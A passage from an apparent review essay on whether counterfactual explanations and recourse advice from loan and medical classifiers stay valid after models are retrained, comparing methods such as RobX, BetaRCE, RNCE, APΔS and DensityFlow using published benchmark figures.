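| Foetal heart monitoring | 48% / 49% | 4% / 9% | 11% / 18% | 0% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% / 30% | 10% / 12% | 26% / 25% | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
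| HELOC | 55% / 61% | 4% / 11% | 25% / 34% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% / 72% | 4% / 24% | 29% / 53% | 2% / 20% | 0% / 4% |

The highest invalidation rate is 94 per cent, on the seizure data, whether retraining uses a new seed or leaves out a single case. If retraining only moved the boundary back and forth, about half of the retrained networks would still approve a point on the original boundary. Rates of 72, 77 and 94 per cent therefore suggest that the search selects errors in neural networks too, at least on some datasets.

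The attack method did much better on several other datasets. One possible reason is that it enlarges its radius in steps and may overshoot the boundary, which would give the advice an unintended margin.

The two methods that favour realistic points usually had lower invalidation rates than the minimum-distance search, but plausibility made little difference in the random forests. The autoencoder's counterfactuals were also 1.6 to 18 times as far from the person as the minimum-distance ones, so their robustness may come from this extra distance as much as from their realism.

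### Distance and margin

Black and colleagues found little evidence for earlier work's suggestion that more distant counterfactuals should survive retraining more often. When they pooled the counterfactuals from all five methods, distance explained 17 per cent of the variation in invalidation rates on HELOC and 6 per cent or less on the other datasets. On the Taiwanese credit data, the minimum-distance method's counterfactuals had a higher average distance than the attack method's (2.65 versus 0.75), but also a higher invalidation rate with new seeds (72 versus 24 per cent).

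Black and colleagues also prove that distance from a boundary can be a misleading measure of robustness in networks with more than one boundary. Suppose a network approves incomes between £45,000 and £50,000 and refuses those just above. An applicant advised to earn £49,900 would be £4,900 past the first boundary but only £100 below the second, so a small shift in the second could invalidate the advice. A linear classifier has only one boundary, so this problem cannot arise.

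A margin may still be useful despite the weak correlation. A person's distance from x' is their distance to the boundary, which varies greatly between people, plus any margin beyond it. An applicant far from the boundary can therefore receive a distant counterfactual that has no margin. Pooling such applicants with others hides the effect of moving one person's counterfactual further. Black and colleagues themselves conclude that stable counterfactuals seem to need more than the minimum distance.

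### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues looked for a better signal than distance in how smoothly the network behaves around x'. Their theorem covers a restricted kind of retraining, in which only the last layer of weights changes, from w to some w' no more than Δ away. It concerns the average slope of the network's score over a set of points associated with x', which indicates how a nearby boundary lies. If the earlier layers' output changes at a rate of at most K over these points, retraining can change the average slope by no more than

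K · [ s · ‖w − λw'‖ + ½(‖w‖ + ½Δ) ]

Here s is the steepness of the function that converts the network's raw output into a probability, and λ is the ratio of the new steepness to the old. The value of s is 0.25 when that probability is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent. The bound is therefore lower where the network is smooth and confident.

The theorem is a weak basis for a guarantee. Black and colleagues say that it does not directly bound the invalidation rate. The bound is also loose. If retraining changes nothing, so that w' = w and Δ = 0, the slope doesn't change, but the formula still allows a change of K‖w‖/2. Confidence doesn't affect this term, so the theorem supports looking for smooth regions more strongly than looking for confident ones.

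Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks within a fixed radius for the point x' that maximises

∫ f(t · x') dt, for t from 0 to 1

where f is the network's approval score. This is the average score along a straight line from the point where every feature is zero to x', which the method estimates from ten points on the line. Black and colleagues arrived at it through several simplifications of a formula that rewarded confidence and penalised steep slopes. Much of the line may lie far from x', so the theorem alone gives little reason to expect the method to work.

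In the experiments, the corrected minimum-distance counterfactuals had an invalidation rate of zero on three of the six datasets after both kinds of retraining, and the highest rate on any dataset was 13 per cent. The correction added distance, ranging from 17 per cent of the original on the seizure data to about 14.5 times the original on HELOC. The autoencoder method usually produced counterfactuals that were even farther away, but on HELOC its counterfactuals were closer.

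Stable Neighbor Search uses only the deployed network, and no calculation on one network can determine R(x') for every possible learning algorithm. Its success shows that, for these datasets and training procedures, the deployed network contained useful information about the retrained networks. Black and colleagues could establish this only by training those networks, so a bank with a different training procedure would have to repeat the check.

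### Noisier data, and advice that moves

Retraining can also change the advice itself. Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, generated about 100,000 counterfactuals to study how they change as data become noisier. They used six synthetic datasets and three real ones: German Credit, Adult, and Give Me Some Credit, which concerns serious late payment. They added random noise to the features and flipped some of the labels, then trained ordinary and Bayesian logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks at each noise level. Four search methods supplied the counterfactuals:

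- an exact search based on integer programming, for the logistic regressions only
- DiCE, here with a random search
- NICE, which uses neighbouring cases in the data
- a method that learns to search by reinforcement learning

They measure movement as the distance between a person's counterfactual at a given noise level and the one at the lowest level, divided by the latter's distance from zero. On a synthetic dataset with 40 features, the median movement for logistic regression with exact search rose from 0.22 at low noise to 0.89 at medium noise and 1.19 at high noise. On the two most complex of their main synthetic datasets, a 25 per cent fall in accuracy doubled or tripled the movement. On Adult, the accuracy of random forests fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while the median movement with NICE grew 28 per cent, from 36 to 46 in the units of the paper's graph.

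In most combinations the movement levelled off once accuracy had fallen to about 0.7, which Christodoulou and Sun suggest means that the counterfactuals stabilise. However, two unrelated points drawn from the same bell curve around zero would score about 1.4 on this measure, and on the 40-feature dataset every combination reported at high noise had a median of about 1.2. The new counterfactuals for that dataset may therefore have had little in common with the original ones.

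For example, the classifier wrongly predicted that one 28-year-old in the Adult data earned no more than $50,000. At the lowest noise level, the counterfactual had a capital gain of $40,640 and an age of 25. At the next three levels, the capital gain was $61,569, $82,140 and $81,960, and the age was 25, 61 and 19. Accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent over the same range.

These counterfactuals came from logistic regression and DiCE, and much of the movement may be due to DiCE. On a synthetic dataset without categorical features, the median movement for logistic regression at low noise was 0.00 with exact search, 0.00 with NICE and 0.82 with DiCE. All three methods explained the same kind of classifier, so DiCE's random search probably moved the advice by itself. Comparing two runs at the same noise level would have shown how much. Christodoulou and Sun also added the noise before splitting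 the data into training and test cases, so the people receiving advice may have changed along with the classifier.

No combination of classifier and search method was the most stable in every case, and more accurate classifiers did not always give more stable counterfactuals. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, random forests were more accurate than neural networks at the highest noise levels, but their counterfactuals moved further.

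These figures measure how far counterfactuals move when the model is retrained, not how often they stop working (the invalidation rate). Suppose a bank tells an applicant to reach £45,000, then retrains its model, and the new threshold is £42,000. The counterfactual has moved by £3,000, but the old advice still works. If the new threshold is £45,001, the counterfactual has moved by only £1, but an applicant who reached exactly £45,000 will be refused. Movement matters mainly to someone who asks for advice twice and gets two different answers.

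### Smaller training sets

Christodoulou and Sun mention limited data as a source of uncertainty, but their experiments vary the noise and omit some features without reducing the number of training cases. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). They trained 20 neural networks per dataset, each after dropping a different random set of cases. They computed nearest counterfactuals from one network chosen at random and counted how many of the 20 networks approved these counterfactuals.

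| Dataset | Cases dropped | Nearest counterfactual: valid | Nearest: distance | Adjusted: valid | Adjusted: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,000 of 7,844 | 76% | 0.89 | 97% | 1.39 |
| German Credit | 100 of 670 | 58% | 1.11 | 90% | 2.39 |
| Adult | 1,000 of 15,081 | 89% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.08 |

One of the 20 networks produced the counterfactual and so approves it by construction. Among the other 19, validity was about 75, 56 and 88 per cent. It was lowest on German Credit, the smallest dataset, although the datasets differ in other ways.

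The number of cases removed from the training data poorly predicts how much advice will fail. Noorani and colleagues removed 13 per cent of the HELOC training data and found an invalidation rate of about 25 per cent. Black and colleagues removed a single case from the same dataset and found a rate of 30 per cent. Both searches minimised the sum of absolute changes. Differences in the networks, their training and other details of the search must matter at least as much as the amount of data removed.

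### Using many models to give steadier advice

The adjusted counterfactuals in the table come from a method that consults all 20 networks. Each network i gives x' an approval score m_i(x') between 0 and 1, and Noorani and colleagues combine the shortfalls from 1 into a single risk:

(1/θ) · log( average over i of exp( θ · (1 − m_i(x')) ) )

When θ is close to zero, this is the average shortfall. As θ grows, the least favourable network gets more weight, until only that network affects the result. The method moves x' until the risk is below a chosen limit. The table uses θ = 1 and the strictest limit reported for each dataset. With θ = 10 on German Credit, validity reached 100 per cent, but the distance rose from 1.13 to 3.39.

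These results are probably too favourable as estimates of R(x'), because Noorani and colleagues measured validity on the same 20 networks that the search used. A search that uses one network can select that network's errors, and a search that uses 20 can still select errors they share by chance, though to a lesser extent. The averages also leave out people for whom the method found no suitable counterfactual.

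Another option is to let the ensemble make the decision and explain its combined output. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested this for feature attributions rather than counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random seed, and grouped them into ensembles. They measured how often two ensembles agreed on a person's five most important features and on whether each feature helped or harmed the person's case.

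On Give Me Some Credit, the median agreement was 50 per cent between single networks and 95 per cent between ensembles of 20. On HELOC, single networks almost never agreed, and an ensemble needed 12 networks to reach about 40 per cent. Ley and colleagues reached the same level with two trained networks and extra variants of them. They made the variants by adding small random changes to the weights and by taking networks from a path of low error between the two trained networks.

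Averaging should similarly stabilise where counterfactuals lie, but it does not by itself make them valid. Suppose a bank's income threshold varies by about £1,000 between training runs. If the bank averages 100 independent runs, the threshold varies by only about £100, so two such ensembles will produce almost the same counterfactuals. But the nearest counterfactual still lies exactly on the current threshold, so the next ensemble is as likely to refuse it as to approve it, a problem the 400-tree forests also had.

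Averaging does reduce the margin needed to protect applicants. If a bank averages several training runs, advice to earn an extra £200 would protect most of its applicants, while a bank that used a single run would have to ask for about £2,000 more to give the same protection. The most useful methods therefore combine several models and require more than a bare majority of them to agree, as Forel and colleagues do with trees.

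*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* describes a recent method of this kind. It trains 40 models on bootstrap samples, records their average approval score for every training case, and then trains a generative model of what people with a given average score look like. To advise an applicant, it looks for a nearby point that resembles people whose average score is at least γ. A bank can raise γ for safer advice without retraining anything. Unlike BetaRCE, by Stępka and colleagues, this method doesn't have to run the whole ensemble at every step of the search.

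The paper also describes γ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but an average score doesn't quite measure that. If all 40 models give a score of 0.6, the average is 0.6 and every model approves. If 24 models give a score of 1 and 16 give 0, the average is also 0.6, but only 60 per cent of the models approve. The method also doesn't formally guarantee that any particular model will approve the result.

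Each group chose its own retrained models, so it is hard to tell from these experiments which method protects applicants best. Kostrzewa and Zięba criticize the whole field for this, and their benchmark tests six robust methods on the same people and the same changed models.

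## Evidence from testing methods under eight kinds of model change

Kostrzewa and Zięba used each method to generate one counterfactual per case, kept it fixed, and then changed the model in eight ways. On each of four datasets (Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC), they trained five base networks that differed only in their starting weights. They selected up to 250 cases that each network had rejected. They then built 25 changed networks of each kind for every base network, or 1,000 per dataset, and used none of these to tune a method or to search for counterfactuals.

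The last column of the table gives the average share, across datasets, of test cases for which a changed network's decision differs from the base network's.

| Kind of change | How the changed networks differ | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training set redrawn with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or number of layers | 4.69% |
| New initialization | New random seed, same data | 4.57% |
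| Label update | 1, 5 or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight penalty | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Extra training cases from a reserved pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1, 5 or 10% of training cases removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Small random change to the weights, up to a fixed limit | 0.95% |

On the Breast Cancer dataset, a new initialization changed fewer than 5 per cent of decisions but invalidated half of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues. Networks with different initializations disagree mainly near the decision boundary. Most people in a test set are far from that boundary, but a search for a nearby counterfactual stops close to it.

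R(x') refers to a change of both sample and seed, but none of the eight kinds of model change combines the two. The bootstrap networks use the same seed as the base network, and the newly initialized ones use the same data. The figures below may therefore somewhat overestimate R(x').

### Counting the requests that fail

A method could look robust by giving advice only in easy cases, so Kostrzewa and Zięba report three rates. Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual. Base validity is the share of those counterfactuals for which the base network gives the desired outcome. Empirical robustness is the share of changed networks that also give that outcome, averaged over the counterfactuals that are valid for the base network. Multiplying the three rates gives end-to-end robustness, the share of requests that yield advice that works both before and after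 the change.

For most methods, end-to-end robustness is the same as empirical robustness, but ROAR is an exception. It approximates the network near the applicant by a linear classifier and looks for advice that survives the worst bounded change to that classifier's weights. On Wine Quality, its empirical robustness was 93.1 per cent, but the base network approved only 72.8 per cent of its counterfactuals. Its end-to-end robustness was therefore

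1.00 × 0.728 × 0.931 = 0.678

which is lower than that of simply returning the nearest approved training case (0.820).

The next table gives empirical robustness averaged over the eight kinds of change, followed by distance, which is the average change per feature in units of that feature's median absolute deviation. The table also includes RBR, which models the data near the boundary as a mixture of bell curves and guards against the least favourable mixture close to the fitted one.

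| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% / 1.16 | 58.6% / 0.45 | 60.2% / 0.31 | 52.1% / 0.44 |
| Nearest training case | 94.8% / 1.55 | 85.9% / 1.20 | 82.0% / 0.72 | 83.1% / 0.86 |
| RBR | 77.1% / 1.10 | 81.7% / 0.54 | 76.5% / 0.33 | 66.8% / 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9% / 1.23 | 93.2% / 1.31 | 93.1% / 0.41 | 92.7% / 0.48 |
| APΔS | 58.5% / 0.69 | 83.5% / 0.28 | 95.7% / 0.24 | 94.7% / 0.36 |
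| RNCE | 98.5% / 1.57 | 97.9% / 1.34 | 98.9% / 0.86 | 99.2% / 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% / 1.86 | 99.3% / 1.13 | 97.1% / 0.53 | 97.8% / 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% / 1.92 | 100.0% / 1.36 | 99.9% / 0.80 | 100.0% / 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% / 2.62 | 100.0% / 2.32 | 100.0% / 1.30 | 100.0% / 1.37 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of change. On Breast Cancer, Wachter's method ranged from 50 per cent under a new initialization to 96 per cent under bounded parameter changes, and APΔS varied even more.

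### Certificates for bounded changes to the weights

RNCE and APΔS both assume that the future network will have the same architecture as the current one and that no weight will change by more than δ. They differ in how they check the networks that meet these conditions.

RNCE comes from Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, and guarantees approval by every network in the set. The guarantee is easiest to see for a linear classifier that approves when w·x' ≥ 0. Changing each weight by up to δ can lower the score by at most δ times the sum of the absolute feature values, so the advice is safe if

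w·x' − δ · Σ_i |x'_i| ≥ 0

In one example, the score is −x₁ + x₂ and δ is 0.1. The point (0.7, 0.7) fails because its score of 0 could drop to −0.14. The point (0.7, 0.86) passes because its score of 0.16 could drop by at most 0.156. For a neural network, an optimisation program computes a lower bound on the score over all allowed weights. In its basic form, RNCE then returns the nearest training case that passes this check.

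Exact checking becomes slow for large networks. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether some network in the set refuses x' is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The paper's method, APΔS, draws n random networks from the set and accepts x' if all of them approve it. If a share R or less of the set approves x', the probability that all n networks approve it is at most Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, this is about 0.001. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that at least 99.5 per cent of the set approves x', though the remaining 0.5 per cent may include the networks that retraining tends to produce.

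On Breast Cancer, APΔS kept 94 per cent of its counterfactuals valid under bounded parameter changes, but only 16 per cent under a new architecture and 11 per cent under a new initialization. The choice of δ explains much of this. Kostrzewa and Zięba set δ to the largest weight change they saw while briefly updating the base network on a reserved pool of data. The Breast Cancer pool has 57 cases, enough for eight update steps. Each step moves a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, and δ came out at about 0.0075. On Diabetes, ten steps gave about 0.0097. On these two datasets, δ therefore mostly reflects the number of update steps, so the smallest dataset got the smallest margin, even though networks trained on little data are likely to vary more. On Wine Quality and HELOC, where δ was 0.034 to 0.050, APΔS reached about 95 per cent.

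A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated δ from independently initialized networks, they got 0.62 to 0.71 on Breast Cancer, more than 80 times the original value, and APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the people they tried. Distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. If two hidden units swap places along with their connections, the network makes the same decisions, but its weights may be far from the original ones.

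RNCE shows the opposite mismatch. Its radius was only 0.005, yet its counterfactuals stayed valid on an average of 97.9 to 99.2 per cent of changed networks. Marzari and colleagues report something similar for an earlier interval method on a credit dataset. The certificate covered weight changes of up to 0.05 and retraining moved the weights by up to 1.28, but all 50 counterfactuals stayed valid. The certificates don't explain these results, and a different training procedure could invalidate the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificates.

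Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that complete retraining can move the weights arbitrarily far. For that case, they suggest retraining several models and raising δ until the advice given to a validation group leads to approval under all of them. A bank that does this is using δ to adjust the margin, no longer as a limit on how far the weights will move, and its evidence that the margin is large enough comes from the retrained models.

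### Asking a sample of future models

BetaRCE makes no assumption about weights. Instead, it counts approvals among models that the bank trains with the changes it expects, such as new seeds or redrawn data. Stępka and colleagues turn this count into a lower bound for R(x'). They start from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which expresses little prior knowledge about R(x'). After a approvals and b refusals, this becomes

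Beta(0.5 + a, 0.5 + b)

The lower bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value that this distribution exceeds with a probability of 0.95. The bound is about 0.94 if all 32 models approve x' and about 0.88 if 31 do. A bank that uses 32 models and wants R(x') to be at least 0.9 therefore needs all of them to approve x'. If the starting counterfactual fails this test, BetaRCE searches outwards from it for the closest point that passes.

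The bound is valid for a point chosen before the votes were seen, and 32 approvals for such a point would imply an expected R(x') of about 0.98. But BetaRCE tries many points and keeps the closest one that passes, so the winner's curse applies too. In the tests by Stępka and colleagues on HELOC, advice with a target of 0.9 survived in 88 per cent of new bootstrap models and 90 per cent of models with new seeds. They attribute the small shortfall for bootstrap models to the method's confidence level, which allows for some errors. Selection seems at least as likely an explanation, because both figures are well below 98 per cent. A bank could check this by testing the final advice on models that the search did not use.

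In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, BetaRCE did better. It used 32 bootstrap networks with the base network's starting weights, and stayed above 91 per cent for every dataset and kind of change, including changes that its sample did not represent. Stępka and colleagues also tested advice on changes it was not built for and found that it usually still worked, although advice built for other kinds of change sometimes did up to 4 percentage points worse under bootstrap retraining.

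### RobX perturbs the advice

RobX uses only the base network and its training data, yet its advice remained valid in at least 99.4 per cent of changed networks for every dataset and kind of change. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbing the input to a fixed classifier reveals little about retraining.

The explanation starts with what RobX perturbs. It tests local stability at the counterfactual instead of moving the applicant. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, draw K points x_i from a Gaussian distribution around x' with standard deviation σ. They compute

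S(x') = (average of f(x_i)) − (standard deviation of f(x_i))

where f is the classifier's approval score. If S(x') is below a threshold τ, RobX looks for nearby training cases that the classifier approves and whose own stability is at least τ. It then moves x' towards them in small steps until x' passes too.

RobX helps in the example of the bank that looks only at income, where the nearest counterfactual is £45,000. Suppose RobX uses noise of £1,000 and τ = 0.5, and the score is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. At £45,000, half of the noisy points fall below the threshold, so the average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and S is zero. RobX raises the recommended income until about 85 per cent of the noisy points earn approval, at roughly £46,050. The five retrained classifiers have thresholds of £42,000, £44,000, £45,500, £46,000 and £48,000, so four of them approve the new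 income, while only two approve £45,000.

With noise of £100, however, RobX would stop at about £45,105, and three of the five would still refuse. The noise scale therefore acts as an assumption about how far the boundary will move, and that distance depends on the learning algorithm L. RobX works when this assumption happens to suit L, but we can't tell from h and x alone whether it does.

Dutta and colleagues state further assumptions in their theorem. A retrained model's average score at x' must be above S(x'), and at training points its standard deviation must be at most V. Then, if a training case passes the test with τ > 0.5, the probability that the new model refuses it is at most

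V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

With V = 0.1, this is 10 per cent when τ = 0.8 and 50 per cent when τ = 0.6. Both assumptions are about retraining, and an auditor can't check either on the base model. The theorem also covers only training cases, and RobX usually stops before reaching one. Like the local-smoothness theorem of Black and colleagues, it is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee of the result.

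### The training case or the stability test?

RobX combines the stability test with a move towards real data, and either could explain its success. The nearest-training-case baseline helps separate the two effects because it uses real data without a stability test.

Average robustness was between 52 and 68 per cent for Wachter's counterfactuals and between 82 and 95 per cent for the nearest approved training case. Choosing the nearest approved case therefore gives much of RobX's advantage over an ordinary search without perturbing anything. But the distance was also 1.3 to 2.7 times as large, so some of the gain may come from a larger margin rather than from the data.

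Comparing the baseline with RobX's balanced setting is fairer, because their distances are more similar. RobX's advice was 11 to 23 per cent further away, but robustness rose to at least 99.9 per cent on every dataset, a gain of 5 percentage points on Breast Cancer and 14 to 18 on the others. RNCE achieved almost as much by filtering the training cases with its certificate instead of with noise. Whichever test a bank uses, rejecting approved training cases that lie too close to the boundary seems worthwhile.

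The stability test appears to matter more when the model changes more. Dutta and colleagues trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on half of the training data, then retrained them on the other half with slightly different settings. When distance was measured as the sum of absolute changes, 35 per cent of nearest training cases remained valid on HELOC and 66 per cent on German Credit. With RobX, these figures rose to 100 and 98 per cent, but the distance also rose, from 0.96 to 1.61 on HELOC and from 0.76 to 2.21 on German Credit.

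They also tried requiring a higher approval score. On HELOC, 30 per cent of the counterfactuals from one ordinary search method stayed valid when it required a score of 0.5, and 92 per cent when it required 0.7. Their average distance rose from 0.21 to 0.59, still far below the 1.52 that RobX needed to reach 100 per cent from the same starting points. The main drawback was that the high-scoring counterfactuals looked less like real applicants.

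### The price of the last few percentage points

RobX's balanced advice on HELOC had an average distance of 0.96. This is equivalent to changing each of the 20 features by nearly its median absolute deviation, which is a lot to ask of a loan applicant. The strict setting raised the distance to 1.37 with no visible gain in robustness.

APΔS averaged 94.7 per cent on the same dataset at a distance of 0.36. An applicant who follows RobX's advice therefore has to make about 2.6 times as much change for 5 more percentage points. On Wine Quality, RobX requires 3.4 times as much change for 4 more points. Whether the extra change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a second refusal would be and which changes the bank is likely to make to its model. On Breast Cancer, the low distance of APΔS does not make up for how badly it protected applicants against retraining.

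APΔS found closer counterfactuals than Wachter's method on all four datasets, although it also required a margin. An exact search for the nearest counterfactual would have returned points at least as close as those from APΔS, so the extra distance in Wachter's results must come from its approximate search or from how Kostrzewa and Zięba tuned it.

### When the noise misses a false approval region

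RobX can fail when its noise is small compared with the width of an accidental approval region. For example, the classifier that approves from 0.40 to 0.44 does so because of one wrong label at 0.42; under the true rule, approval starts at 1. With Gaussian noise around 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.01, about 95 per cent of the points stay inside the region, and S is about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only 16 per cent do, and S falls to −0.21.

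Moving towards a stable training case doesn't help when the noise is small. An applicant at 0.30 is first advised to reach 0.40, which fails the test. RobX then looks for a nearby approved training case that passes, and the nearest one is the mislabelled case itself. If τ is 0.5, RobX stops at about 0.41, which the classifier will refuse once somebody corrects the label and retrains it. With noise of 0.1, RobX would ignore the false region and advise the applicant to go past 1, but it would also reject a genuine group of approvals in an equally narrow region.

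The benchmark provides little evidence about this kind of failure because its networks were unlikely to create such regions. Each had two layers of 32 units. Kostrzewa and Zięba stopped training once validation error had not improved for 30 passes and restored the best pass, a standard way to prevent overfitting. Their label updates put wrong labels in the training data of the changed networks, but not in that of the base networks that produced the advice. RobX's 99.4 per cent was therefore measured on fairly smooth networks that were not heavily overfitted.

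The noise scale also matters for ordinary networks. Stępka and colleagues tested RobX with τ = 0.5 and noise variances of 0.01 and 0.1 (standard deviations of 0.1 and about 0.32).

| Dataset | Valid after bootstrap, variance 0.01 | Valid after bootstrap, variance 0.1 | Distance (l1), variance 0.01 | Distance (l1), variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87% | 95% | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| HELOC | 81% | 96% | 2.34 | 3.94 |

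The threshold τ has a similar influence. When τ is 0.5 and the score rises steadily near the boundary, S reaches 0.5 about one standard deviation of the noise past the boundary, whether the slope is steep or gentle. A higher τ requires a greater distance, especially where the slope is gentle. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the balanced threshold at the median stability of training cases from the desired class, so RobX's advice had to be at least as stable as a typical approval. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.74 to nearly 1.

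*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* reports much weaker results for RobX at a low threshold. The default version used the lowest threshold, starting from 0.5, that produced a valid counterfactual for every person in a validation group. The test models were trained on bootstrap samples from a separate 40 per cent of the data, which is a harder test than redrawing the original training set. On HELOC, RobX's counterfactuals stayed valid under 79 per cent of neural networks but only 43 per cent of logistic regressions. On Diabetes, the figures were 77 and 41 per cent, although some of the counterfactuals that failed under the neural networks were also invalid under the base network.

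Using the highest workable threshold raised these figures to between 93 and 99.6 per cent in three of the four cases, but the figure for logistic regression on Diabetes was 74 per cent. A linear classifier can't contain a false pocket of approval, so the whole boundary must have moved further than RobX allowed for. Forel and colleagues also found that RobX failed on Spambase, which is another reason not to rely on a single setting. A bank can only find out whether its noise scale and threshold are suitable by retraining some models.

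### Does dense data mean agreement?

A different way to avoid unreliable regions is to stay where the training data are dense. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, build a method called DensityFlow on this idea. They assume that wherever members of the desired class are more common, plausible classifiers disagree less:

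if p(x₁ | approve) > p(x₂ | approve), then σ²(x₁) < σ²(x₂)

Here p is the density of approved people and σ² is the variance of the approval score across classifiers. If μ is the average score at x' and t is the approval threshold, and μ is above t, the share of classifiers that approve x' is at least

1 − σ² / (σ² + (μ − t)²)

Dutta and colleagues use the same inequality for RobX. Lower variance improves the bound, so if the assumption holds, moving to denser regions should make the advice safer as long as the average score doesn't fall.

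The assumption is plausible as a tendency but can't be true everywhere. Where approved and refused people are equally common, the density of approvals may be high while classifiers still split evenly between approval and refusal. Models can also agree where the density is low. Dutta and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who is exceptionally good in every respect, whom most models would approve even though hardly anyone in the data is similar. Tan and colleagues themselves note that some legitimate cases are rare and that the data may include few members of certain groups, so a method that favours dense regions could give those people worse advice.

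To measure density, they train a network to distinguish approved people, refused people and uniform random noise. In an ideally trained network, the raw output for "approved" minus the raw output for "noise" equals the logarithm of p(x | approve) plus a constant. A second network then moves each applicant along a smooth path, with penalties for distance, for missing the desired class and for ending in a low-density region. On Adult, disagreement between classifiers rose sharply as this density score fell. The trend on HELOC was similar but less regular.

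The main experiment used seven kinds of classifier, including neural networks, random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, so it concerns model multiplicity rather than retraining. The table gives the average share of these classifiers on which the advice worked.

| Dataset | DensityFlow | Without density | Without queries to the seven | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
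| COMPAS | 72.9% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| HELOC | 75.7% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
| Blood donation | 66.2% | 49.5% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

Removing the density term lowered approval on all four datasets. The drop was clearest for blood donation, at 17 points. On HELOC it was only 4 points, less than the variation between runs without the term. The first column probably overstates how often new classifiers would approve the advice, because DensityFlow queries the same seven classifiers that are later used to test it. The version without these queries is closer to a fair test, and on three of the four datasets more than a quarter of the classifiers rejected its advice.

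Comparing CROCE, the consensus method described earlier, with the baseline PPCEF gives a more direct test of density against agreement. PPCEF uses a similar generative model but is given only the class people belong to, so it searches for dense regions without using the agreement among CROCE's 40 bootstrap models. The table shows how much of each method's advice on HELOC remained valid in models trained on the separate 40 per cent of the data, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes.

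| Base classifier | PPCEF: valid / distance | CROCE, γ = 0.7: valid / distance | CROCE, γ = 0.9: valid / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 65% / 1.79 | 93% / 2.20 | 98% / 3.25 |
| Logistic regression | 42% / 1.80 | 99.9% / 3.38 | 99.8% / not comparable |

For logistic regression, the lower setting, γ = 0.7, already secured almost every approval, so that is the setting at which to compare distances. The distance there was nearly twice PPCEF's, so some of the improvement may come simply from going further past the boundary. The evidence is clearer for the neural networks, where approval rose by 28 percentage points with only 22 per cent more distance. Knowing where models agree therefore improves approval considerably over knowing only where the data are dense.

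These models were trained on people who were not in the training data of the base classifier or the 40 consensus models, so this test also comes closer to R(x') than most of the others. It still relies on the assumption that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 for the neural networks added another 5 points but increased the distance by almost half.

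## What the gap means for users and auditors

Someone who defends ordinary counterfactuals can accept all of these results and still see no problem, because a counterfactual explanation describes the deployed classifier h. If h refused an applicant on £30,000 and would have approved the same person on £45,000, the explanation is true and stays true however the model is later retrained. On this view, a low retraining validity R(x') describes other classifiers, which had no part in the decision.

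Whether this objection succeeds depends on what people want from the explanation. They may want an account of a past decision, advice for a new application, or evidence about whether the developer's procedure is sound.

### Accounting for a past decision

The objection holds for past decisions. An applicant who asks why a bank refused them last week is asking about the classifier the bank used then. If the bank answered with what most retrained classifiers would have done, it would not be explaining the decision it made.

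Forel and colleagues distinguish recourse from explaining a classifier's output, such as a medical diagnosis, to the people who rely on it. They argue that counterfactuals that do not survive retraining fail at both purposes, and they call such explanations "only noise" from the training procedure.

This reply seems too strong, because noise can be the true reason for a refusal. In the example with the mislabelled case, the bank would tell an applicant at 0.60 to go down to 0.44. This is bad advice, but it accurately describes the classifier and gives the applicant good grounds for a complaint. A method that returned only counterfactuals that survive retraining would give the applicant the true threshold of 1 and hide the fault.

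A counterfactual can also fail after retraining without being noise. In the income example, all five retrained thresholds lay between £42,000 and £48,000, so the applicant needed a much higher income in every case, and only the last few thousand pounds varied. The counterfactuals for linear classifiers A and B are better described as noise. A's nearest counterfactual raises both features equally, while B's raises almost only the first, so the reason for the refusal depends on the seed.

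An auditor can distinguish these cases by computing a new counterfactual from each retrained classifier. If the new counterfactuals change the same features by similar amounts, the original explanation mainly lacked a margin. If they change different features, Forel and colleagues' argument is convincing.

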